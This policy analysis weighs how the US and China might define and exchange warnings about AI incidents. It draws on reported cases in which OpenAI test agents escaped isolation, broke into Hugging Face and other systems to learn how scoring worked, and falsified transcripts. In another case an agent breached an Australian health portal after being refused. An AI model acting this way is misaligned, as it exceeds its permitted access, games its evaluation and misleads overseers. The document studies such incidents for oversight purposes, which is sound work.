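The choice between the three meanings has practical consequences. The table applies each meaning to a chatbot that runs on a frontier model, a model that designs proteins, and software that picks out targets for a drone.

| System | All AI, as in Trump's order | Frontier models only | Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier chatbot | Included | Included | Included only if it far outperforms people in practically every field |
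| Protein-design model | Included | Excluded, because it is specialised | Excluded, however well it designs proteins |
| Drone targeting software | Included | Excluded, because it is specialised | Excluded |

All three are also AI in the ordinary sense of the word, which is the one China appears to use.

The chatbot is the easiest case to classify. It falls within the talks unless the two governments mean to discuss only machines that far surpass humans, and neither has published anything to suggest they do.

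A protein-design model proposes chains of amino acids that should fold into proteins with a useful shape. A researcher might ask for a protein that sticks to a virus and blocks it. The model fits the definition in American law because the researcher sets the objective and the model makes recommendations. It cannot hold a conversation or write software, so it is not a frontier model. But it might also help someone design a toxin, and Bessent has named the spread of biological weapons capabilities as a possible subject of the dialogue. A dialogue limited to frontier models could therefore leave out a system relevant to that subject.

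The drone software may be smaller still. It compares camera images with the kinds of object it has learned to recognise, then marks a target or, in some designs, attacks it. These are predictions and decisions that affect the real world, so the software falls under the American legal definition and outside both narrower meanings. International Business Times reported that Bessent described the presidents' November understanding on military decisions as applying to "SI". The understanding covers the drone software if he meant all AI, but if he meant only frontier models, either country could let its drones choose their own targets without breaking it.

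The ambiguity does little harm as long as officials only exchange views, and the two governments have benefited from this kind of ambiguity before. Liu shows in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that in May both used the phrase "strategic stability" to mean different things. Liu calls the result a "mutually useful ambiguity", which allowed each government to claim success at home.

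A promise about "SI" needs a clear definition, because each side needs to know when the other has broken it. If the two countries agreed to test every "SI" system before release, the broad definition would require them to test spam filters. Neither would do so, and each could then accuse the other of cheating. If the promise covered only frontier models, a company could release a dangerous protein-design model untested without breaking it. A later agreement that used the American term without defining it would also be a problem for China, because the United States could change its definition and then argue that its promise had narrowed.

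Negotiators can avoid most of this by describing the systems that each promise covers, without agreeing on a name for the technology. A promise about biological risks could apply to any model that gives substantial help in designing dangerous proteins or viruses, whatever its size. A promise about weapons could apply to any software that selects targets. The two governments would still have to agree on what counts as substantial help and write the description in both languages.

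## What would count as an incident

Bessent has described the incidents that the proposed channel would cover in different ways. In September he said it would be used to report AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* reports that in October he talked about what the two governments should do if something went wrong with AI. By November he wanted either government to be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

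These descriptions cover different events. A flaw in widely used software can threaten national security even if no AI model has misbehaved, and some serious misbehavior by a model threatens no one's security. Bessent also didn't specify in his first description whose national security he meant. If he meant that of the country reporting the incident, each government would have to tell its main rival about its own weak points, which neither is likely to do. The channel makes more sense as a way to warn the other country of a danger it faces.

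For the purposes of the channel, an incident is an event involving AI that is serious enough for one government to warn the other about it. The notification threshold is the level of seriousness at which each government would expect a warning. Neither government has publicly defined an incident or specified the threshold. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

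### What experts expect the channel to cover

Three American experts told VOA, the US state broadcaster, what they thought the two governments might report. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into a website or another online system in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital having to close because an AI system accidentally attacked its computers. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson divided incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI.

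Their answers can serve as rough definitions, though none of them was drafting a treaty. Triolo's depends on what the agent did. An official can apply it quickly, because a company usually knows whether its agent had permission to enter a system. However, it treats a break-in at a weather website the same as one at a power station. Chan's depends on the damage, which may take weeks to establish. Sisson's depends on the cause and does little to rank incidents by seriousness, although she thought both leaders should quickly be told of any that affected nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure. Neither of her categories covers an accident involving a product already on the market, but such an accident might well harm the hospital in Chan's example.

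Another possible test is whether the incident could reach the other country. Speakers at a Brookings event in October hoped the two governments would find a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents "crossing borders or potentially crossing borders", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). This test is narrower than Triolo's in one respect, because an American agent that broke into an American website would not count unless the trouble could spread abroad.

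Lists of incidents written for domestic use are a poor guide to what the two governments should tell each other. A letter published by the Office of Senator Banks in May 2026 includes a question about what AI companies should have to report immediately to the US government. Its examples are China stealing the weights of an advanced model (the trained parameters that make it work), a model trying to copy out its own weights, and unexpected behaviour that endangers national security. Washington would want to know about the theft, but it would hardly use a channel for friendly warnings to tell China about it.

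### Four kinds of event

People use "AI incident" for at least four kinds of event. The first is an accident, in which an AI system causes harm nobody intended and its operators can stop the system once they notice. For instance, an agent told to free up space on a hospital's server might delete the appointment records.

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop, is more serious. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) defines it as the risk that advanced systems become "too autonomous and too capable for humans to reliably oversee and correct". The three Americans discussed the subject with researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing shortly before Trump's visit in May. Their definition suits a research programme, but it is a poor trigger for a warning because it describes a gradual change. A government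 that waited until humans could no longer oversee AI would warn too late. The channel needs a definition that identifies particular events, such as an agent that keeps running after its operators have tried to shut it down.

In deliberate misuse, a person uses AI to cause harm, for example to hack into a bank. The two governments share an interest in warning each other about criminals and terrorists who do this. But neither wants to report its own hackers, so both would break a rule that covered all AI-assisted attacks from the start.

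In the last kind of incident, a company discovers that its model can do something dangerous, or uses the model to find a weakness in a system that many people rely on. There may be no victim yet and no obvious start. None of the three experts' definitions covers this kind.

The distinction matters because a government receiving a warning needs different things in each case. After an accident, it needs to know how to repair the damage. If a company has lost control of an agent, it needs to know which connections to cut. After an attack, it wants to know who was responsible. After a discovery, it needs time to improve its defences before others learn the same thing.

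### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It gave them fewer safeguards than its public products have and intended the agents to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for six days to investigate.

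Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve, so they looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the attack did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to fool.

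The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world and says its customers' data was unaffected.

This was arguably a loss of control rather than a mere accident. The attack on Hugging Face began around 10 July, but OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July. OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what they were doing, but it could not readily do so before it had noticed the attack.

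Triolo's definition would have required a warning to Beijing, because it includes intrusions in either country and the agents had broken into an American company's systems. Sisson's would have too, because this was unexpected behaviour during research. Chan's probably would not, because nobody has reported serious physical or economic harm. The result under the cross-border test is less certain. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) on Hugging Face, so an intruder there could in principle have affected Chinese developers. There is no evidence that the agents did.

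Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have spent those four days investigating a coordinated attack from the United States, while Washington knew no more than Beijing did. LaRoche worries about this kind of misunderstanding. A call on 20 July might have prevented a crisis, but no channel could have provided the explanation before OpenAI had it.

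An early warning would also have contained mistakes. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators had so much material that they had to rely on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to read most of it. A sensible rule would therefore let governments send a warning first and correct it later.

### The Australian health portal

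An OpenAI agent had already broken into a foreign government's website by then, though nobody outside the company knew. The agent was researching medical spending during an internal exercise. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 19 June the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body. The date comes from documents the Australian government tabled in parliament. Earlier reports differed; KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), for example, gave 18 July.

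The portal held totals on health spending and drug subsidies but no records of individual patients. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Ministers were still angry. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" when the portal refused its requests.

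Australia also objected to how long it took to be told. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. It emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days.

Read literally, Triolo's definition would not have required Washington to warn Beijing, because Australia is neither the United States nor China. Chan's would not have required it either. Sisson's would cover the agent's behaviour, but she did not discuss whether each government should tell the other about incidents in third countries. Washington seems to have had little reason to tell Beijing about this incident, except that it might show what American agents could do next.

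If the portal had belonged to a Chinese health ministry, the harm would have been just as small, and Chan's test would still not require a warning. But Beijing would have been at least as angry as Canberra, and much less inclined to believe that the agent had acted on its own. The harm test is therefore too narrow for intrusions into government systems, because the other government will care who got in even if nothing valuable was taken.

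### The PHP flaws

In October 2026 researchers announced two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites. The flaws could let an attacker take over a web server without a password, and at least one had existed for more than a decade. AI made them much easier to exploit, though it did not create them. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes researchers at Wiz, a Google-owned security company, who said that demonstrating an attack had been at the edge of what human experts could do until frontier models "substantially reduced that barrier".

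Researchers at another company, Calif, had built working attacks by early August, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. PHP's developers and a group of technology companies then prepared fixes in private. They planned to publish the fixes on 22 October but had to release them a day early because the details had leaked on the 20th, as IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* reports. Attackers made millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution. The PHP Foundation said it had seen no successful attacks, but the security firm Patchstack said it had confirmed several.

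This case began with the discovery of a dangerous capability, and attempts at misuse followed. When researchers found the flaws, no agent had broken in anywhere, nobody had suffered harm and no one had attacked, so none of the three experts' definitions would have required a warning in August. After the leak, Chan's definition would have applied if attacks had caused serious damage, and Sisson's if the attackers had used AI. Bessent's phrase about national security fits the case from the beginning, because governments also run websites on PHP.

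But an early warning would have been risky. By sharing what they knew, the American companies could have helped China protect its websites, but they would also have told a rival's hackers how to attack everyone else's. The leak showed that the secret was already hard to keep. Amazon detected attempted attacks before the official announcement and did not know how the attackers had learned of the flaws, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026). Mint lists no Chinese companies among those that worked on the response.

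A secret warning with full details would have been dangerous before the fixes were public and redundant afterwards, when Beijing could read about them like everyone else. Washington could instead have told Beijing on 20 October that a critical PHP update was about to appear and that Chinese agencies should have staff ready to install it. That would have helped without explaining the flaws.

### The weakness in HAWK

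HAWK was a proposed method for making digital signatures, which computers use to check who sent a message or software update. Its designers meant it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. It was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

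Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery harmed no users, and it may have kept a flawed standard from going into use. None of the three experts' definitions would have required a warning to Beijing. Because Anthropic published its results, Chinese and American cryptographers could read them at the same time.

Bessent's phrase is harder to apply. The weakness in HAWK did not threaten national security, but a model that can find such weaknesses might. If it found one in a signature scheme that banks and armies already used, the discovery would be serious enough to qualify. It would also be valuable to an intelligence agency, so the government that learned of it first might prefer to exploit the weakness, and a general promise to report AI incidents would be unlikely to stop it.

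The following table applies the definitions to the four cases.

| Case | Kind of event | Triolo: an agent breaks in, in either country | Chan: serious physical or economic harm | Sisson: research accident or deliberate attack | Bessent: could affect national security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Arguably loss of control | Warning | No warning | Warning | Arguable |
| Australian portal | Accident or loss of control | No warning, as it was in a third country | No warning | Warning, if third countries count | Doubtful |
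| PHP flaws | Discovery, then attempted misuse | No warning | Only if attacks did serious damage | Only for attacks using AI | Warning |
| HAWK | Discovery | No warning | No warning | No warning | Arguable |

### Setting the threshold

If the threshold is too low, the channel will carry more warnings than anyone can usefully read, and an official who receives several a day about minor intrusions may overlook one about a power grid. Information Age reports that OpenAI found the Australian breach by reviewing "billions" of agent runs. Even one warning for every ten million runs would mean hundreds from a single company. Cyprus Mail reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of their agents accessing outside systems.

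Each warning would also reveal sensitive information. To explain the Hugging Face attack in July, Washington would have had to disclose that OpenAI had a powerful unreleased model, what it could do and how it had escaped OpenAI's safeguards. Companies guard such information even from people they trust. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, but to protect its intellectual property, it let METR include only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public version of METR's private report. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

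A low threshold would also make the promise easier to break. If Washington had promised in 2025 to report every intrusion by an American AI agent into a foreign government's systems, it would have been breaking that promise from June 2026 without knowing it. Beijing might have taken the failure to report for concealment.

A threshold can also be too high. Chan's standard would probably have produced no warning in any of these four cases, except possibly PHP, in a year when AI incidents alarmed governments around the world. Officials might then use the channel for the first time in the middle of a disaster. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism was easily achievable for both countries but questioned whether they would use it effectively.

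The governments could avoid some of this by handling different kinds of incidents differently. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two governments should agree on protocols for classifying incidents. Chan has suggested starting with "selective sharing", with each side giving limited information about incidents of concern, including ones that are already public. This would suit the Australian breach and HAWK, which officials could discuss at an ordinary dialogue meeting. They could keep urgent warnings for events that are still under way and could reach the other country, and send the gravest straight to the leaders, as Sisson proposes.

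Under such a system, Washington would have sent an urgent warning about Hugging Face only if it had learned of the attack while the agents were still active and thought they might reach Chinese systems. The PHP leak on 20 October would have been a clearer case, because attackers could use the flaws against servers in both countries within hours. This seems better than sending a warning about every misbehaving agent or waiting until a hospital has to close.

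### The rule for nuclear accidents

The United States and China already belong to the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which deals with a similar problem. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Governments adopted the convention that September, and it took effect a month later.

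The convention requires a government to warn other countries when an accident meets three conditions. The accident must involve a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor or the transport of nuclear fuel. It must have released radioactive material or be likely to. And the release must have crossed a border, or be able to cross one, in a way that could be of "radiological safety significance" for another country. The government must then notify countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. It must say what happened, when and where, and follow up with information that helps them limit the consequences.

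Parts of the convention would transfer well to AI. It requires a government to give warning when harm across a border is possible, without waiting for the damage that Chan's definition requires, and the first message can be short. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, and the two countries could treat military AI the same way.

The treaty works without an exact threshold, since it does not define "radiological safety significance" or give a figure for it. In 1990, the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency gave officials more guidance by introducing a scale for rating nuclear events, which now runs from 1 to 7. Washington and Beijing could also start with a general phrase and develop a scale from experience. Bessent's "national security" is too vague even as a starting point, because it does not specify that the danger must reach the other country.

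However, the border condition would exclude far fewer incidents for AI. Radioactive material takes time to spread, and forecasters can estimate where the wind will carry it. An agent with internet access can reach a computer in Shanghai as easily as one in San Francisco, so nearly every escape could cross a border. Negotiators would need a stricter condition, such as evidence that the agent had tried to enter systems in the other country or was exploiting a flaw in software that both countries use.

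Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle for AI than for reactors. A foreign engineer learns little about building a better reactor from the time and place of an accident, but an account of how an agent broke into a server might help someone do it again. The convention covers only accidents, so a government does not have to use it to report a weakness its scientists have found in a common reactor design. There is a good case for leaving discoveries like HAWK out of the AI channel too.

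Neighbouring countries can also check for themselves whether a nuclear accident has happened. Sweden detected the radiation from Chernobyl without being told by Moscow, so a government that hides a large release will probably be caught. But an intrusion by an AI agent may look like any other hacking, or go unnoticed. Australia's security agencies did not detect the intrusion at Medicare, and the country learned of it only because OpenAI looked through its own records.

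That makes companies' duties at least as important as the promise between governments. Triolo told VOA that both countries would need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home before they could agree on when to tell each other. In November, Australia's government accepted a recommendation to consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). "Misaligned" here means contrary to what the developer intended, so a company would have to report an agent that broke into a website even if it did no damage. A domestic rule can reasonably be that broad, because the government can decide which few reports are serious enough to pass on to Beijing or Washington.

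## How a warning would reach the other government

Suppose an AI agent run by an American company breaks into computers in China. Before Beijing can receive a warning, the company has to notice what its agent has done and tell someone in Washington. American officials then have to decide whether the event is serious enough to report, and send a message. Chinese officials have to decide whether to believe it and how to respond. If the agent is Chinese, the same steps apply in reverse. A warning can fail at any of these steps, but the September agreement deals only with the message between the two governments.

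The two governments have published almost nothing about how a warning would reach the other side. In mid-November, EconoTimes could still find no public statement about who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

### What companies notice

The company that runs an agent is often the only one that can see what the agent has been doing. Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that some of this year's break-ins became known only because companies reported themselves. Companies can also be slow to notice a break-in, and even a fast hotline cannot make up for that delay. OpenAI's monitoring took about nine days to raise the alarm over Hugging Face, and the company took more than seven weeks to record the Australian breach.

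The most detailed public discussion of this problem is an October 2026 Project Syndicate commentary by Lizzi Lee, who studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and Simon Hedlin, who studies policy on open-weight models. They argue that the leading AI companies in both countries do not currently give their governments the information that the channel would need. The Slovene newspaper Delo printed the commentary, and the Mexican newspaper Vanguardia published a longer version as *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*.

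Open-weight models make the first step even harder. A company that runs a model on its own servers can search its records for signs of trouble. Lee and Hedlin note that it sees much less of how people use the model once it has published the weights. This matters most for China, because many of its best models are open-weight. If someone in a third country used a Chinese model to attack an American bank, the developer might first learn of it from the news. Bessent wants each government to warn the other about incidents involving "its" models, but Beijing could hardly do that for models that nobody in China can monitor.

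### What companies have to report

A company that does notice an incident may have no duty to tell its government. No US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, Lee and Hedlin write. Two bills on the subject, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. Some states have passed laws of their own, and China has rules on cyber incidents that apply to AI companies along with everyone else. The main rules and promises are these:

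| Rule | What companies report | To whom, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Nothing specific to AI | No recipient or deadline |
| White House Accord, September 2026 (voluntary) | Problems that their own controls and auditors find | The company's board, with no deadline |
| California law, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or an authority such as the police within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
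| New York law, due to take effect in January 2027 | Safety incidents involving frontier models | The state, within 72 hours |
| Chinese rules on cyber incidents, in force since November 2025 | Serious harm to networks or data | The provincial internet regulator within four hours, though operators of critical infrastructure have only one hour to tell their own regulators and the police |
| Chinese rules on software flaws, in force since September 2021 | Security flaws in a company's own network products | The industry ministry, within two days |

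California's law is the closest thing the United States has to a duty to report AI incidents, but it would miss many of the events the two governments might want to discuss. Most of the incidents it defines as "critical" involve death or injury. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to somebody being hurt. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, but some of the agents falsified records, so OpenAI and California could have disagreed about whether the company had to report it.

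California's Office of Emergency Services is allowed to pass reports to the federal government, but it does not have to. Fifteen days is also a long time to wait if an agent is still breaking into servers.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a two-page agreement that Trump and the heads of six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models, including for unintended hacking. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. A committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems found. The accord could well help companies find more misbehaving agents, but it doesn't help a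 warning reach either government, because the reports go only to the board. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The Trump administration has not ruled out a legal duty to report, however. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that on 4 October the president announced an AI task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. The task force has 120 days, until early 2027, to report to Trump. It can only recommend a reporting rule, so the United States is unlikely to have a federal duty before the incident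 channel opens, unless the channel is very late.

China's reporting deadlines are much shorter, but they come from rules about damage to networks and data. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American website, the damage would be in the United States, so it is doubtful that the company would have to report it in China within four hours, or at all. Lee and Hedlin say that the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, now also requires safety tests for AI, controls on models' behaviour, ways of tracing models, and safeguards against loss of control. These requirements are meant to prevent incidents, and they help the channel only if companies must also report when the safeguards fail.

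Chinese officials can ask a company what happened even without a law that requires an answer. Lee and Hedlin think the Chinese government faces none of the political obstacles found in the United States. But a Chinese company that expects punishment has a reason to keep quiet, as does an American company that expects a lawsuit. A reporting rule would probably work better in either country if companies that reported promptly received some leniency.

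### Judging what happened

Once a report arrives, someone has to work out whether it is true and whether it concerns the other country. In Washington the natural candidate is the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISSI, which was called CAISI before it added an S for "super intelligence". Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at $15 million. Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million, although British developers released one notable model in 2025, compared with 59 from American developers.

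If the center spread its money evenly over those 59 models, it would have about $250,000 for each, to cover both staff and computing. That may pay for a modest set of tests, but not for anything like METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Lee and Hedlin doubt that any federal agency will have enough computing power to run its own tests, and they note that the White House Accord seems to leave most testing to the companies. In an emergency, American officials would therefore rely heavily on the account of the company that had caused it.

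Keeping someone on duty is easier. There are 168 hours in a week, so staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. Two desks, one for a technical specialist and one for a diplomat, would need ten. At an assumed $250,000 a person, ten people would cost $2.5 million a year, which is a sixth of the center's budget but a trivial sum for the federal government. Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who he thought could work in existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

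Lee and Hedlin say that many of China's best technical people work at research institutes that cannot inspect a company's internal logs. Investigators would need those logs most. Without them, an official could confirm that an agent had attacked an American server but would struggle to determine whether anyone had told it to.

Lee and Hedlin want Washington to require testing and set rules for outside auditors. An industry body or a government agency would choose and pay the auditors. They would also be useful for the channel, since a foreign government has little reason to trust a company's description of its own mistake.

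### Who would send the message

Between the May and September summits, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed a design that fills some of the gaps the two governments have left. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, they suggest that the State Department could run the American end with support from the Commerce Department's testers. The State Department already hosts the American half of an older warning system, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, where a diplomat is director and a senior military officer is deputy. The new office could copy that staffing, with a model tester in place of the military officer.

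Karson and Koh propose that China's foreign ministry and Cyberspace Administration run the Chinese end of the channel together, or that the Cyberspace Administration take the lead. The first option would give the State Department a familiar partner that lacks technical knowledge, while the second would put the Americans in touch with technical staff immediately. Both options are civilian, which Karson and Koh prefer because political disputes tend to interrupt military contacts first.

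None of this matches the talks so far, which Treasury and trade officials have led. That may not be a problem, because the officials who negotiate a line don't have to be the ones who answer it. But nobody has said publicly that Bessent intends to hand it over, and a trade negotiator's office would be poorly suited to receiving an urgent warning about a power station in the middle of the night.

Karson and Koh would keep the messages factual. A warning might give the time an agent escaped, the kind of systems it was attacking, the internet addresses it was using and whether its operators had stopped it. It would leave out intelligence and arguments about who was to blame. They would also have the two sides exchange routine messages when nothing is wrong, so that the staff know each other and the equipment works. Al-Sayed sees a further benefit in short messages with a fixed format, because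 agreeing on the format would make the two governments start thinking about technical and organisational questions they might otherwise put off.

### The record of earlier lines

The model for all such channels is the line between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive, while both countries' forces stood ready for nuclear war. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to install a direct link. It used teleprinters, though films show a red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate and think before replying. Operators tested the link around the clock.

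The leaders first used the Washington–Moscow hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean and used the line to tell Moscow that they were going only to investigate. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft, but they needed his message to know their purpose. An AI warning would have to do much the same. The United States used the line again in the 1973 war, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) recounts.

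In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union added the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. The centres exchange routine notices, such as advance word of missile launches, at any hour. In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. According to War on the Rocks, President Barack Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Such a warning can arrive without changing what the other side does.

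The United States and China set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and the Defense Telephone Link, between their militaries, in 2008. Their record is poor:

| Year | Event | What happened on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | NATO bombs the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Calls on the leaders' hotline go unanswered |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | Calls on the leaders' hotline go unanswered |
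| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | China leaves the Defense Telephone Link dormant |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | The Chinese military does not connect the US defense secretary's call |

In the last case, as Kimmel recounts, Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link. China's defence ministry later said that by shooting the balloon down, the United States had failed to create a proper atmosphere for talks. The link is not much use in a crisis if one side will talk only when the atmosphere is good. It is also slow by design. Karson and Koh report that a call requires 48 hours' notice.

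Technology explains little of the difference between the two records. Washington and Moscow each believed that a mistake could destroy them within the hour, so neither had anything to gain by ignoring a message. Chinese leaders have not felt the same urgency about a collision or a balloon. They have left calls unanswered to show anger, much as they suspended the climate talks in 2022. Beijing may also see an advantage in being hard to reach, because American commanders who cannot count on a phone call have a reason to stay farther from China's coast.

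The staff of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers also exchange routine notices that treaties require, so sending one is not a political gesture. Under New START, the nuclear arms treaty that expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices. The US-China lines have had no comparable traffic, and each call on them has been notable in itself. China can give notice when little is at stake, as it did in September 2024, when it told the United States in advance about a long-range missile test over the Pacific.

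Kimmel fears that China would ignore an AI hotline in a politically sensitive incident, as it ignored Austin. The risk is real, but unlike an unanswered telephone call, a written warning that lists internet addresses to block is useful even if the official who receives it has orders not to reply. Beijing could show its displeasure and still protect its power stations. This is a strong argument for making the channel a text link and for sending warnings to the technical staff who need to act on them, as well as to political leaders, who may not wish to be seen talking.

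China also has its own reasons to want such warnings. Karson and Koh point out that its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and that Xi has spoken of technology slipping out of control. They think the channel is safest if both governments fear roughly the same things, because then neither can demand a concession for taking part. If Beijing believed that only American agents were out of control, it might see the channel as a favour to Washington.

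### Whether to believe it

A government that receives a warning still has to decide whether it is true. LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". The sender may be lying, since a country that had attacked a power grid would have good reason to call it an accident.

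An invented example shows how much a warning can be worth. Suppose a blackout hits a Chinese province and Chinese engineers trace it to an AI model running in the United States. Before hearing from Washington, officials in Beijing put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30% and the chance of an accident at 70%. They also expect that Washington would send a warning in 80% of accidents. In an attack it would send one only 20% of the time, as a cover story. In 100 such blackouts, they would expect this:

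| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Deliberate attack | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

If a warning arrives, Beijing is in one of the 62 cases in the first column. Of those, 6 are attacks, so its estimate of the chance of an attack falls from 30% to about 10%. If no warning arrives, 24 of the remaining 38 cases are attacks, so its estimate more than doubles, from 30% to about 63%.

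All of this depends on the gap between 80% and 20%. If Beijing thought that an attacker would send a warning just as often as an innocent government, both a warning and silence would leave the chance at exactly 30%. Promises of honesty do not widen the gap, because an attacker can make them too. Washington could widen it by revealing details that an attacker would want to hide. For example, it could warn Beijing before Chinese engineers had traced the fault, hand over the agent's logs, or shut the model down at a stated time so that Beijing could see the intrusions stop. A careful attacker might do some of this, so none of it is proof, but each step means an attacker would have to give up more to send a false warning.

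A government that mistook an accident for an attack might do far more damage than the accident itself. Al-Sayed notes that conventional and nuclear command systems share some networks, and that American nuclear policy leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks that have very serious consequences.

The example also shows why the lack of reporting rules matters to other countries. If the blackout was an accident and the American company has not noticed it, or has noticed and told nobody, the American government will not know to send a warning. Beijing expects a warning in most accidents, so it will now think an American attack more likely than not.

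Beijing could allow for this. Suppose it knew that American companies told their government about only half of the accidents in the example that would otherwise have led to a warning. Washington would then send warnings in 40% of accidents instead of 80%. With everything else unchanged, silence would raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack only to about 36%, and a warning would lower it only to about 18%, so Beijing would learn less from both. But Chinese officials might not make this allowance, because they are used to having broad authority over their own technology companies and may find it hard to believe that the White House did not know what OpenAI was doing.

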